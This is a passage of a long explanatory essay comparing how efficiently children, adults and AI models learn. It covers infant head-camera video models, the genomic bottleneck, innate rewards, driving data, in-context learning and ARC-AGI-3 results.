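A newer collection, BabyView, has better video from more children. *Zero-shot World Models Are Developmentally Efficient Learners* (Aw, Kotar and colleagues, 2026) describes a network trained on 868 hours of it, about three months of waking life. The network received one frame and a tenth of the patches of a second frame from less than half a second later, and had to fill in the rest of the second frame. The first frame showed what everything looked like, so the extra patches mainly helped the network work out what had moved.

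This training also let the researchers extract information from the network without labelled examples. To find the edges of a mug, they shifted one small patch of it and had the network predict the next frame. In the prediction, the rest of the mug moved with the patch and the table stayed where it was, so whatever moved belonged to the mug. They used similar methods to extract motion and depth. The network was more than 90% accurate at identifying which of two points was farther away. It also scored close to 100% in most categories of a physics test, which included predicting what happens to an object when a hand pulls away the one supporting it.

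Aw and colleagues then repeated the training with only 132 hours of video from a single child, and the results were similar on most tasks. The 2026 network learned only from BabyView, whereas an earlier version of the project, *Learning visual cognition from children's visual experiences* (Aw, Lee and colleagues, 2025), used two pretrained components, which made it hard to credit the children's video alone.

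The choice of method made a large difference. After training on its usual huge collection of video, V-JEPA 2 did about as well on the physics test as the other model did after training on BabyView. A version of V-JEPA 2 trained on BabyView did not. This difference between models trained on the same childhood footage is evidence that a lack of sensory data does not explain the whole gap.

The physics test covers only fractions of a second and does not measure whether the network still represents a toy after it rolls behind a sofa. Even so, the result helps make sense of the BabyLM models that scored near chance on everyday knowledge after training on 100 million words. Sight seems to be an efficient way to learn some of what those models did not learn from text.

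### Connecting sights with words

A child also has to connect what she sees with what people say. In 2024 Wai Keen Vong and colleagues trained a network on 61 hours of SAYCam video from one child, with transcripts of the speech around that child. They trained it to give similar internal codes to a frame and the words spoken at that moment, and different codes to mismatched pairs. The network learned to match some words with the right objects, so a small part of one child's experience contains enough information to learn at least those matches.

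Video from children's head cameras may add little that today's methods can use. In *EgoBabyVLM*, Lin, Rust and colleagues (2026) trained two common types of image-and-language model on 863 hours of such video from the BabyView dataset, then tested them on nouns, adjectives and eight kinds of sentence. Both did little better than guessing. When the same designs were trained on a comparable amount of captioned photographs, they came close to CLIP, a model trained on captioned images from the web.

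The likely reason is that people seldom describe what a child is looking at. A father may say "Shall we go and see Grandma?" while his daughter stares at a shoe. Lin and colleagues had an existing model rate how well each remark fitted the view at that moment, then compared these ratings with those for randomly shuffled pairs. A score of 0 means that real pairs fit no better than random ones, and 1 means that the two sets of ratings do not overlap. Captioned photographs scored 0.92, instructional videos 0.19 and BabyView 0.01. The rating model had learned from web images and might be poor at judging a toddler's shaky view, but BabyView also scored far below the instructional videos with a second model built to handle video.

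Children still learn words from this poorly matched material. They get far more of it, since 863 hours is only about a twentieth of a four-year-old's waking life. They also have information the recordings lack or barely capture, such as the feel of the shoe, the memory of Grandma and a sense of what the father wants. Or they may have a better way of learning. The experiment can't separate these explanations, so Lin and colleagues have turned it into a public competition in which entrants may change the method but not the data.

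### Choosing what to learn and whom to learn from

A network trained on head-camera video also can't choose what it sees next to check its own guesses. The recording preserves only the child's choices about where to look.

The game of Twenty Questions shows how much choosing what to learn next could matter. A player who halves the remaining possibilities with each question can find one item among a million with twenty answers, while a player who is told what the item isn't, in random order ("it isn't the teapot"), needs about half a million answers on average. Real data falls between these two cases, because a paragraph of ordinary text rules out far more than one possibility.

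The psychologist Alison Gopnik has long argued that children learn as scientists do, by running experiments. Some of the best evidence comes from play. In *Serious Fun*, Laura Schulz and Elizabeth Bonawitz (2007) gave preschoolers a box with two levers that made toys pop up. Some children saw what each lever did. Others only saw the two levers pressed together, so they couldn't tell which lever did what. When a new box appeared, children in the first group tended to move on to it, while those in the second group tended to keep playing with the old one, which they still had something to learn about.

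Children also learn from what teachers leave out. Bonawitz and colleagues (2011), in *The Double-Edged Sword of Pedagogy*, gave preschoolers a toy with several functions, including a squeak. Children who watched an adult deliberately demonstrate the squeak mostly repeated it, and they discovered fewer of the toy's other functions than children who saw an adult set off the squeak seemingly by accident. They seem to have reasoned that a teacher who knew the toy would have shown them anything else worth seeing. That inference saves time when the teacher is thorough, but here it kept them from finding what else the toy did.

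These experiments show that children choose informative evidence and draw conclusions from a teacher's intentions, but not how many words or hours of experience this saves over a childhood. Knoche doubts that carefully arranged lessons explain much of human efficiency, because children pick up most things without anything like a curriculum and adults learn languages faster by immersion than in class. His argument is about lessons that someone else plans, so it applies less to a child who decides for herself what to investigate, which a blind child can do as well as a sighted one.

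Machines can get some of the same benefits. A commenter on Knoche's post observed that people get feedback on their own mistakes, whereas pretraining mostly uses text written by others, and predicted that more training would use the model's own attempts. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards already does this. Feedback is easy to provide in mathematics, where a program can check a thousand attempts in a few seconds, but much harder to provide for physical tasks in a kitchen, where each attempt requires real objects or a good enough simulation of them.

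## Evolution as a form of pretraining

A newborn's brain is the product of hundreds of millions of years of natural selection, while a language model starts as random numbers. In a February 2026 interview with Patel (*Dario Amodei*), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, offered this difference as a partial explanation for the data gap. He said that a brain starts with regions already connected to particular inputs and outputs, so a model's pretraining may lie somewhere between human evolution and human learning. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy had called pretraining "our crappy evolution" in his essay *Animals vs Ghosts* (2025).

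If evolution is a form of pretraining, the usual comparison between the words a child hears and the tokens a model trains on leaves out the first stage of the child's training. The child's total would also have to include what natural selection had already built in, and nobody knows how to express that in tokens. Evolution might also explain why networks learn so little from head-camera video, since the child watched the same scenes with an inherited visual system.

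Animals inherit useful abilities. A spider can build a web soon after birth, and a whale can swim. *The Genomic Code* (2024) describes the genome as a compressed model of the organism, trained by evolution and passed to each new individual. The dispute is over how much of a trained brain such a model could contain.

Hundreds of millions of years of selection also pass on much less information than hundreds of millions of years of experience would. Quintin Pope, in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, points out that the animals of each generation take many billions of learning steps, but their learning dies with them and only their genes survive. On a simple estimate, if one offspring in eight lives to breed, selection conveys at most log₂ 8 = 3 bits about which genes were better. Sexual reproduction complicates the estimate, but the terabytes of data that those eight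 animals saw and heard never enter the genome.

### How much a genome can hold

The human genome has about 3 billion base pairs. Each position holds one of four chemical letters, and it takes 2 bits to pick one of four, so the capacity is:

3 billion base pairs × 2 bits = 6 billion bits = 750 megabytes

In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, Patel uses this limit against the evolution argument, although he gives the genome's size as 3GB. That is its size as a text file with one byte per letter, which is four times as large as necessary. The smaller size makes his objection stronger. Everyone carries two copies of the genome, one from each parent, but they are so similar that the second adds little information. The table compares the genome with some of what it would have to store if people inherited a trained network.

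| What the genome would have to store | Size | Multiple of the genome |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters at 2 bytes each | 16 gigabytes | 21 |
| A frontier model, 5 trillion parameters (Patel's estimate) at 2 bytes each | 10 terabytes | 13,000 |
| 100 trillion synapses at 1 bit each | 12.5 terabytes | 17,000 |
| 100 trillion synapses at 1 byte each | 100 terabytes | 130,000 |

Even a model that counts as small today would not fit in the human genome. Recording only whether each synapse is strong or weak would take one bit per synapse, and the genome is 17,000 times too small even for that. It also has to specify the liver, the immune system and the rest of the body. Only 1–2% of it, or 7.5 to 15 megabytes, codes for proteins, though some of the rest controls when and where genes are active.

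Neuroscientists call this mismatch the genomic bottleneck. Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues (2024), in *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck*, estimate that a full description of the human cortex would take at least 10¹⁵ bits, because it would also have to list which neurons connect to which. They put the genome's shortfall at five to six orders of magnitude, and *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024) puts it at six or more. Dividing 10¹⁵ bits by the genome's 6 billion gives a factor of about 170,000, which is at the low end of these estimates but still far too large for the genome to store a full description.

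The bottleneck doesn't apply to every animal. The worm *Caenorhabditis elegans* has 302 neurons, so a table of all its possible connections has about 91,000 entries. Its genome can hold roughly 200 million bits, about two thousand times what is needed to record whether each connection exists.

The human genome is too small to list the strengths of the brain's connections, but it might encode a short recipe that generates them, just as a program of a few lines can print a million digits of pi. Such a recipe works only where there is a pattern to exploit, and most facts have none. No rule predicts, for example, that the capital of France is called Paris. So evolution could not have passed down anything like the contents of a web corpus, even if our ancestors had known them.

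### Rules instead of weights

Some rules for wiring neurons are very short. For example, "connect to your four nearest neighbours" builds a grid of any size. Other rules depend on molecules on a neuron's surface, which determine the kinds of cell it connects to. The cortex also repeats similar circuits across its surface, so one description can cover many of them.

Convolutional networks, the standard design for image recognition before transformers, are an example of how much such a rule can do. An ordinary fully connected layer that turns a picture of 28 by 28 pixels into another grid of the same size has 784 × 784 parameters, about 615,000. A convolutional layer can do it with nine, because it slides a window of 3 by 3 pixels across the picture and applies the same nine parameters at every position. The designer has built in the assumption that an edge looks the same wherever it appears,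 so the network doesn't have to learn this separately for each part of the picture, although it still has to learn the nine parameters from random starting values.

In an online discussion with Byrnes, another writer argued that the folds of the cortex and its fixed connections to the eyes were so restrictive that they amounted to pretraining. Byrnes replied that switching to a convolutional network also introduces an enormous bias, and nobody calls that pretraining. The other writer agreed that he had used the word too loosely. Byrnes thinks evolution resembles a search over network designs, settings and reward functions. He thinks the cortex, striatum and cerebellum learn from scratch during life, while the hypothalamus and brainstem contain innate machinery, such as the vomiting reflex, and do not learn.

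A genome can also carry learning rules, which determine how a connection changes with experience. *Evolving Decomposed Plasticity Rules for Information-Bottlenecked Meta-Learning* (2021) evolves simple rules for changing the connections of a large artificial network. A rule that applies to every synapse takes up no more of the genome for a large brain than for a small one. Nobody knows what rule the human brain uses. Knoche doubts that it beats the gradient-based training of today's models, because the candidates that biologists find plausible usually do worse on computers.

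### Innate rewards

Adam Marblestone, a neuroscientist who used to work at Google DeepMind, thinks AI researchers have paid too little attention to what the brain is trained to do. In *Adam Marblestone*, another interview with Patel, he suggests that evolution built many specific reward and loss functions, which switch on in different brain areas at different stages of development. Together, these functions would act as a curriculum. For example, a baby might first learn to follow another person's gaze and then use that skill to learn words.

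The main difficulty with this proposal is that a genome cannot encode the specific things a person will learn about. Marblestone's answer, taken from Byrnes, starts with a crude innate circuit that makes a person flinch when something small and dark scuttles towards them. Another part of the brain learns to predict the flinch from everything else the person knows. Soon the word "spider" can trigger the prediction, although the genome does not encode that word. The genome has to supply only the detector, the flinch and the instruction to predict it.

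Such functions would take up very little of the genome. Patel said that a reward function can be a single line of computer code, so a brain might need about a thousand lines. At 50 characters a line, that is 50 kilobytes, less than a ten-thousandth of the genome. Marblestone also cites recent surveys of cell types in the mouse brain, which found many more unusual types in the regions that produce innate responses than in the cortex. He would expect this if most of the genome's instructions for building the brain are for reflexes and drives, because a connection that forms without learning needs cells with distinctive surface molecules. The surveys did not test whether those drives make learning faster.

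In *Ilya Sutskever*, an interview with Patel, the OpenAI co-founder says he thinks human emotions may act like a value function, which estimates how well things are going before the final result is in. A chess player who loses a piece knows at once that something went wrong, while a learner without a value function has to finish the game and then work out which of forty moves was to blame. Sutskever recalls reading about a patient who lost all emotion after brain damage and could still solve puzzles, but took hours to choose a pair of socks. That case concerns decisions rather than learning, and Sutskever says a system can learn without a value function, but more slowly.

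The best evidence that a simple drive can speed up learning comes from video games. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, a player must do many things right before scoring any points, so a program that learns only from its score may never start learning. Knoche points to programs that were also rewarded for reaching unfamiliar situations. One of them, Agent57, beat the standard human benchmark on all 57 games in a well-known collection, though it needed far more practice than a person. Knoche also notes that Byrnes, whose theory Marblestone relies on, attributes the gap mainly to an undiscovered way of learning and planning with a model of the world, rather than to rewards.

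### Squeezing a network through a small genome

Shuvaev and colleagues at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, including Anthony Zador and Alexei Koulakov, tested how much ability a short set of wiring instructions could encode. They used a large artificial neural network, representing the brain, to do the task, and a small one to represent the genome. Each unit in the large network had a label, such as ten binary digits, in place of the molecular tags on a real neuron. The small network took the labels of two units and output the strength of the connection between them.

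The researchers first trained the large network on its task for a short time. They then trained the small network to approximate the resulting connection strengths, and replaced the large network's connection strengths with the small network's output. They repeated this cycle 500 times for the image tasks. Because the small network had far too few parameters to memorize every connection, it had to find regularities in them.

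The table shows how well the large network classified new images after the small network had generated it, but before any training of its own. Guessing would score 10% on both tasks.

| Task | Parameters in the large network | Compression | Accuracy before training | Accuracy of a fully trained network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 636,010 | 322 times | 94% | 98% |
| Handwritten digits | 636,010 | 1,038 times | 79% | 98% |
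| Photographs of animals and vehicles | 1,369,738 | 92 times | 76% | 89% |

On the video game *BeamRider*, compression of about 3,500 times left the starting performance nearly intact, so a tiny genome can produce a network that is competent from the start. This is well short of the factor of 170,000 for a human cortex, but Shuvaev and colleagues argue that the method could go much further, because the minimum size of the small network grows only with the logarithm of the number of neurons. Ten binary digits can label about a thousand neurons, and 34 are enough for the ten billion in the cortex. Labeling neurons therefore takes little information, but this doesn't establish whether a good recipe of that length exists for a human brain.

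On the photographs, the compressed networks improved at the same rate as a randomly initialized network that had reached the same accuracy, so their only advantage was a higher starting accuracy. In a control experiment with the digits, the researchers shuffled the generated connection strengths. Accuracy dropped to chance, but the network then learned much faster than usual. Some of the benefit on the digits must therefore have come from the overall mix of strong and weak connections, which takes only a few numbers to describe.

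Sample efficiency depends more on whether the inheritance helps with a new task. Networks whose genome came from handwritten digits learned to recognize clothing slightly more slowly than networks that started from nothing, apparently because they had to unlearn the digits first. Photographs were better preparation. A network that inherited all its connections from the photograph task learned to read house numbers in about one pass through the training images instead of twenty, and it did just as well when those connections came from a genome 92 times smaller.

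Shuvaev and colleagues then transferred a few layers at a time. A network that inherited only a compressed version of the first layer reached 50% accuracy in about 3.2 passes, compared with 4.8 for one that inherited an exact copy of the trained layer. Inheriting the last two layers made learning slower than starting from scratch. Early layers respond to edges and textures, which appear in almost any picture, while the last layers are specific to the categories in the original task.

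Compression also removed some unwanted behaviors. Simulated cheetahs trained in the ordinary way to run as fast as possible often learned to tumble or slide on their backs. Those that started from a compressed genome, here only about five times smaller than the network, ran normally. When the researchers raised gravity by 50%, the cheetahs that started from a genome adapted within several hundred attempts, much sooner than exact copies of the ordinarily trained ones. *Distilling a Modular Reservoir Through a Genomic Bottleneck* (2026) reports a similar simplifying effect in a network with separate modules and internal feedback. That network performed as well as a directly trained one, and its connections were far more compressible.

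### Inheriting the ability to learn

The experiment was easier than real evolution in one respect, because the large network's training changed the genome directly, as if a blacksmith's children inherited the muscles he had built at work. Shuvaev and colleagues acknowledge that this is biologically unrealistic but argue that the overall effect resembles ordinary natural selection.

Simulations from 2026 removed the shortcut. The researchers briefly trained each network in a population, then scored its performance. The best scorers had offspring that started with the parent's connections from before the training, with small random changes, so they inherited nothing the parent had learned. Selection could therefore favour a network that learned well even if it was useless before training.

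That is largely what happened. In one test, a network had to keep a pole upright on a moving platform for up to 1,000 time steps. After 2,000 generations, the evolved networks kept it up for only about five steps, no better than untrained ones. In a second task, the network learned facts such as that a canary can grow, move, fly and sing. The evolved networks again performed poorly at the start, but after 4,000 generations they needed only 148 passes through the training data to master the task, compared with 1,597 for a network with no evolutionary history.

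This experiment is the better model of what a genome might contribute to human learning, because the offspring inherited a readiness to learn but no usable skill. But it has serious limits. The offspring inherited every connection, without a bottleneck, and selection and testing used the same small set of facts, so the result doesn't show that evolved networks would learn something new any faster. Both this experiment and the one by Shuvaev and colleagues counted passes through a fixed set of examples. A learner that needs fewer passes saves training time, but it may still need just as many different examples.

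### Skills too recent for selection

Sutskever accepts that evolution may have helped people a great deal with sight, hearing and movement, which mattered to our ancestors for hundreds of millions of years. He remembers being obsessed with cars at five and is fairly sure he could already recognize them well enough to drive, although a five-year-old spends most of the time at home and sees little variety. But skill at algebra did not help our ancestors survive. If people still learn mathematics and programming quickly and reliably, he says, this suggests that they "might have just better machine learning, period".

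Writing is about 5,000 years old, or 200 generations, and most people could not read until the last two centuries. Electronic computers have existed for about three generations. Natural selection can spread a simple change in a few thousand years, as it did with the ability to digest milk in adulthood, but there has not been enough time for it to produce machinery for reading, let alone for programming.

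Older abilities must help people learn recent inventions such as reading and programming. Reading draws on sight and spoken language, and people invented alphabets, mathematical notation and programming languages to suit the brains they already had. An adult who learns to program also has decades of experience, which could explain much of how quickly they learn without any inherited ability specific to programming.

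Evolution's contribution to spoken language is less clear. Speech is much older than writing, and Marblestone thinks a few genetic changes in how the hearing and memory regions connect might have been enough to make it possible. Since the BabyLM networks learned everyday grammar from about as many words as a child hears, a child may not need much innate help with that. Children are more likely to need help with rarer constructions, such as the question about the barking dog. A preference for rules based on sentence structure over rules based on counting words would fit easily into a genome and might be what the networks lack, but no experiment has yet shown that children inherit it.

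Evolution can explain fast learning by giving humans either knowledge or a better way of learning than a network has. Inherited knowledge would make the comparison with a blank network unfair, whereas a better way of learning would be a real difference between the learners, even though evolution produced it. The second explanation seems more likely for the skills that language models are mostly used for, because the genome is too small to store much knowledge and algebra is too recent for evolution to have built in knowledge of it. Innate biases about objects, people and speech lie somewhere between the two, and they may account for much of what children learn before school.

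### What engineers would have to find

The genome's small size is encouraging to engineers at first. It holds less than 750 megabytes, including the instructions for building a body, so whatever language models are missing can't be an enormous store of data. The last step in the evolution of the human brain may have been especially short. Marblestone believes that very few genes separate human brains from those of chimpanzees, and that much of the change came from making more of what was already there.

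Engineers don't have to repeat evolution's method either. They borrowed the idea behind convolutional networks from studies of the visual cortex, which saved them an immense search. When they do search, they can calculate which small change to each parameter will improve the result, while selection depends on which animals survive. The Transmitter (2024) interviewed Zador on its podcast about how evolution and development might inspire AI that needs less data, which is the practical hope behind the genomic bottleneck work.

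But a short recipe can still be very hard to find, like the code to a combination lock. The 2026 simulations give some idea of how much computation a blind search takes. With 100 networks in each of 4,000 generations and 100 passes of training per network, the search used around 40 million passes to save each later learner about 1,450. It reduces total training only after nearly 28,000 learners have used the result, and the task was tiny. Knoche expects some of the human inheritance, such as curiosity, to be simple enough to rediscover, but he thinks the drives that evolution tuned to particular circumstances would take a lot of work to recreate. Copying them from the brain would take less work if neuroscientists knew how they worked, but Marblestone, who would like to see a complete map of a mouse brain, says repeatedly that they do not.

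The evolutionary explanation suggests that a compact solution exists. That is consistent with both Byrnes's worry about a sudden discovery and Bouchard's view that nobody knows where to look, so it doesn't help predict when general intelligence will arrive. Karpathy's remark suggests a third possibility, that engineers have already found a substitute for evolution. Pretraining on trillions of tokens may be a wasteful but workable way to get a network past its random start. If pretraining does what evolution did, the pretrained model should learn new things about as quickly as a person.

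## How fast an already trained learner picks up something new

To test that prediction, a researcher can give an educated adult and a pretrained model the same unfamiliar task and count how many examples each needs to master it. This measures marginal sample efficiency. It is a fairer comparison than the number of words a child hears against the size of a model's training corpus, because both learners start with a great deal of knowledge. If the model still needs far more examples, its lack of evolutionary history and a childhood no longer explains the gap. The result also depends partly on which kind of knowledge helps with the task, since the adult has handled objects for decades and the model has read more law and chemistry than anyone alive.

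### A video game without the usual clues

That knowledge can matter a great deal. In *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*, Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) built a game in which the player had to fetch a key and reach a door while avoiding spikes and an angry pink creature. Players got no instructions, but they finished in 1.8 minutes on average, and nearly all went for the key first. The researchers then made versions that looked different but had the same layout and shortest route, and had 120 new people play each version.

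| What the new version did | Average time (minutes) | Average deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (original game) | 1.8 | 3.3 |
| Replaced objects with plain coloured blocks | 4.3 | 11.1 |
| Hid which surfaces could be walked on or climbed | 4.7 | 10.7 |
| Gave objects misleading pictures, such as coins for enemies | 6.1 | 13.7 |
| Hid the surfaces and made each platform and ladder look different | 7.6 | 14.8 |
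| Covered the platforms with blocks, so that objects did not stand out | 7.7 | 20.2 |
| Hid all these object cues at once | 20 | 40 |

In the last version, players wandered almost at random. So many gave up that the researchers more than doubled the pay, and the 20-minute average probably understates the difficulty.

Dubey and colleagues also used a smaller game to compare people with a program that learned from scratch by trial and error. People needed about 3,000 actions with the ordinary pictures and 6,500 with unhelpful ones. The program needed about 4 million either way. The unhelpful pictures therefore reduced the human advantage from about 1,300 times to about 600 times. The program could not solve the larger game, so we don't know how large the advantage would be under the harsher changes. People also kept some useful knowledge throughout, such as that things fall and that the left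 arrow key moves a character left.

A commenter on Knoche's post mentioned a program that learned similar games nearly as fast as people do. It had hand-built notions of objects, physics, agents and goals. It didn't use deep learning, but its speed supports the view that much of the human advantage in these games comes from what people already know.

### Twenty hours behind the wheel

Driving is harder to compare people and machines on, because no machine has had anything like a teenager's upbringing. Patel estimates that a teenager practices for about 20 hours, or 600 miles at 30 miles an hour. According to Knoche, Waymo's cars have driven about 200 million miles by themselves, and Tesla's customers have covered 10 billion miles while supervising the company's driving system. Waymo's total is more than 300,000 times the teenager's distance, and Tesla's is about 17 million times.

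Counting the teenager's whole waking life shrinks the ratios a lot. Sixteen years at sixteen waking hours a day is about 93,000 hours. At the same average speed, Waymo's cars have driven for about 70 times as long, and Tesla's for about 3,600 times as long. Patel says the gap is still at least three to four orders of magnitude after this correction. Tesla's ratio fits that estimate, but Waymo's is too small.

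Mileage is a poor measure of training data. Many of those miles are ordinary trips from which the companies may learn little, but both also train their systems in simulation, in Waymo's case over billions of miles. The companies' cars also have to meet a higher standard than a new driver. A teenager who passes a driving test still has a lot to learn, and a company can't put thousands of cars that drive like that on the road.

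Knoche thinks the small computer in the car explains much of the remaining gap. Tesla's deployed hardware has 16 gigabytes of memory, enough for about 32 billion parameters at half a byte each. A brain has about 3,000 times that many synapses. Smaller models generally need more data to reach the same level, so a company may need an immense number of miles of driving data to make up for a small computer.

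Byrnes argues that no known algorithm could learn to drive as a teenager does, even after a similar childhood. If one could, he says, somebody would already have used it, because that would be far easier than what Waymo and Tesla are doing. He also rejects the possible objection that such a system already exists in principle but would be too big for a car or too expensive to train.

Knoche gives a 60% chance that an existing game-learning method could match a human driver if it had over a thousand times the memory of Tesla's computer and about two years of varied driving. Two years is at most about 17,500 hours, which is far more driving practice than a teenager needs but less than a teenager's total life experience. If Knoche is right, most of the gap in driving would disappear. Until somebody tries it, Byrnes has the stronger argument, because he only has to show that nobody has built such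 a system.

### Learning from a prompt

Pretrained language models allow a more direct test, since they can learn something new without further training. If a user defines a ⊕ b as "twice a, plus b" and asks for 3 ⊕ 4, a good model answers 10, although it has probably never seen the symbol used that way. During this process, called in-context learning, the model's parameters stay the same, and what it learns lasts only while the text remains in its context. Knoche notes that frontier models can often pick up a notation from one example, use an unfamiliar programming interface after reading its documentation once, and follow the conventions of a codebase within a session.

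The simplest known mechanism for this is the induction head. Language models have components called attention heads, which bring information from earlier tokens into the processing of the current one. Suppose a story introduces a character called Zorblatt, and the tokenizer splits the name into "Zor" and "blatt". One head adds to each token a record of the token before it, so "blatt" is marked as following "Zor". When "Zor" appears again, a head in a later layer finds the token with that mark and makes "blatt" a more likely prediction, so the model has learned the name from a single occurrence.

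*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) found that this ability appears abruptly after a few billion tokens of training, just as induction heads form. The paper compares a model's predictions for the opening paragraph of a Harry Potter book before and after the change. The later model did worse where a token was followed by something different from what had followed it earlier, as expected if it had begun to rely on repetition.

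The circuit probably appears late because each half is of little use without the other. Early in training, a model can reduce its loss more easily by learning which words are common and which often go together. *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024) describes a small network, trained on an artificial task, whose loss suddenly fell almost to zero as the circuit formed. In the finished network, blocking the first layer's direct influence on the output lowered accuracy by only a hundredth of a percentage point. That influence had helped earlier in training, so the network had changed how it did the task.

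A model therefore needs slow training before it can learn quickly from a prompt. A few billion tokens is more than a person hears and reads in a lifetime, at Patel's rate of 2,000 words an hour.

Grasping an idea takes much more than repeating a name. In *An Algorithmic Account of Few-Shot Concept Induction in Language Models*, Lepori, Johnston and colleagues (2026) gave small models lists of four words from one category, such as sports. They measured how the first three words changed the model's internal representation of the last one, then tried to predict that change from the average of the four words. For most layers of the network, one fixed formula, fitted to other lists, achieved more than 80% of the best possible score. It also worked, though less well, on categories left out of the fitting.

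This suggests that a model has already learned in pretraining which features tend to matter, for example that being a bird is more often relevant than having a vowel as the second letter. People probably benefit from similar knowledge. However, the experiment used familiar categories, and Lepori and colleagues warn that the result may not hold for a category made up on the spot.

How much a model gains from its prompt also depends on its size and design. Lee, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Sample-Efficient In-Context Adaptation via Sleep*, cite earlier work in which the loss of larger models fell faster as they read further into a text. They got a similar benefit without enlarging the model by having it pause after each block of text and process the block again. With one extra pass, a 1.2-billion-parameter model predicted unfamiliar code as well as an ordinary model that had read 2.1 times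 as much of it. Three extra passes raised that ratio only to 2.4.

### Generalizing from a single number

People can learn a lot from one example. In the number game, a player sees up to four numbers and judges which others between 1 and 100 belong with them. Given only 15, people tend to accept numbers close to 15 and, to some extent, other multiples of 5. In *Concept Generalization in Humans and Large Language Models*, Bazigaran and Sohn (2025) gave 255 sets of numbers to OpenAI's o1-mini and compared its answers with published human answers. Given a single number, the model mostly accepted only that number.

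Bazigaran and Sohn explain the difference with Bayes' rule, which says how plausible a concept h should be after seeing the examples X:

P(h | X) ∝ P(X | h) × P(h)

Here P(h) is how plausible the concept was beforehand, and P(X | h) is how well it fits the examples. If somebody picks k examples at random from a concept with n members, the fit is (1/n)ᵏ. For the examples 2 and 8, "even numbers" has 50 members, so its fit is 1/2,500. "Powers of two" has six members, from 2 to 64, so its fit is 1/36, almost 70 times higher.

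If 15 is the only example, "multiples of 5" has a fit of 1/20 because it has 20 members, while "15 and nothing else" has a perfect fit of 1. A learner that always chooses the concept with the best fit, and ignores how plausible it was beforehand, will therefore never generalize from a single example. Of the variants Bazigaran and Sohn tried, one that works this way matched o1-mini best. People's answers were much closer to a version that uses prior plausibility and averages over several concepts.

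With four examples, o1-mini came about as close to the standard Bayesian model as people did, so its weakness was specific. That weakness is also easy to overstate, because the question "what belongs with 15?" has no correct answer and psychologists had already shown that the standard model captures human behaviour. O1-mini is also a 2024 model, though GPT-4o and two others that Bazigaran and Sohn tested generalized even less well.

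### Unfamiliar games in 2026

*ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) describes a newer test that measures experience directly. It consists of puzzle games on a grid of coloured cells. Players aren't given instructions or told the goal, so they can learn the rules only by acting and seeing what happens. The designers avoided words, familiar symbols and resemblances to existing games. Scores depend on how many actions a player takes compared with people. Reasoning between actions doesn't count, so a model can analyse each observation at any length.

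In March 2026 people could solve every game, but frontier models scored below 1%. The foundation argued that the models' reasoning was still tied to the subjects they had trained on, and that machines that could adapt highly efficiently were still a long way off.

Six months later, a model did better than people on the foundation's own measure. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports scores of up to 99.9%. At its highest reasoning setting, the model used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. The human figures came from roughly 500 members of the public and included only players who finished the level, which makes them harder to beat. ARC Prize says it had expected people to remain more efficient than machines in their use of actions. By November, models from Google and Anthropic were also scoring above 97% on ARC Prize's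 leaderboard, while many smaller or cheaper models remained below 10%.

GPT-6 Astra's result depended heavily on memory. Its best score was 62.7% when it could carry forward only the notes it wrote, and it came close to 100% only with access to its earlier reasoning. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes the same effect in an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. In one game, no frontier model had passed the first level under the official set-up, but GPT-5.6 Sol completed all six levels once it could keep its reasoning and compress long histories. Both models learned the games in context, without any change to their parameters.

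The games also differ from most real situations in that their rules are fixed and every level has a definite end. Practice on similar puzzles may also have helped the model. The foundation believes that developers had trained their models, deliberately or not, on many puzzles like those in its two earlier tests. Google's Gemini 3, for example, used the tests' colour code in its reasoning even though the prompt didn't mention it. But the human players had played other games before too, and the result is still strong evidence that a frontier model can now learn a small, unfamiliar world from as little experience as a person needs.

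Other tests suggest that this isn't yet true of every model or every kind of material. In *ConceptARC at Scale* (2026), a study of visual puzzles, models often worked out a rule but failed to apply it consistently to further cases. The best overall score was 63%, from a 27-billion-parameter model, which is small by current standards.

Models also have difficulty learning from a long text. The 1,899 tasks in *CL-bench* (2026) rely on material written by experts, such as the rules of an unfamiliar system, that is unlikely to have been in models' training data. Without that material, GPT-5.1 solved only 0.9% of a sample of 1,000 tasks, so a model has to learn from the text. *Agentic Context Learning with Self-Discovered Specification* (2026) tested twelve methods for helping models do this and found that they improved little on supplying the whole text.

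### Skills that have to last

A person who learns a colleague's notation on Monday can usually still read it on Friday, but a model has to read the explanation again in each new session unless its developers build the skill into its parameters. Patel sees the largest remaining gap here. He says an educated person doesn't need a hundred professors to learn another programming language, while developers hire at least hundreds of experts for each skill to write sample answers, grading criteria and explanations of their reasoning. He mentions job listings for people who turn old documents into polished Word files.

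A student practicing a new skill might try a textbook problem once or twice, whereas a model in reinforcement learning makes hundreds to thousands of attempts at each task. A model that succeeds once in a thousand tries needs about a thousand attempts to get one success to learn from. Marking an attempt right or wrong also provides at most one bit of information. A teacher can tell a student which step went wrong, which may save many further attempts.

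Patel's evidence concerns what developers buy, which may be far more than a model needs. Developers want the model to do the job reliably for millions of customers without a page of instructions each time, and an extra thousand examples costs little compared with the revenue at stake. The repeated attempts are the model's own work on one problem. They use a lot of computing but require no new problem from outside, so they are better evidence of how much computation is needed for practice than of how much data is needed. The number of experts is harder to dismiss, but it still doesn't show the smallest number that would be enough.

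When a model already has most of a skill, training it on very few examples can be enough. Skianis and Likas (2026), in *Weight-Space Programming Writes In-Context Learning and Matches Fine-Tuning in Language Models*, used six simple tasks, such as giving a word's opposite, a country's capital or a number plus seven. With no examples, a model of half a billion parameters scored close to zero, usually because it repeated the input. With 16 examples in the prompt, it averaged 89%. Updating its parameters on the same 16 examples gave 87% to 88%, depending on the method, although the researchers used another 30 labelled items to choose the training settings.

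The trained-in skill depended more on the prompt's wording, though. When the researchers reworded the prompt as a question and answer, the model with examples in its prompt still scored 89%, but one of the trained versions fell from 88% to 48%. The model must also have learned most of the opposites and capitals already, so the examples mainly showed it what to do with them. Teaching it something new is harder, and that is the case Patel has in mind.

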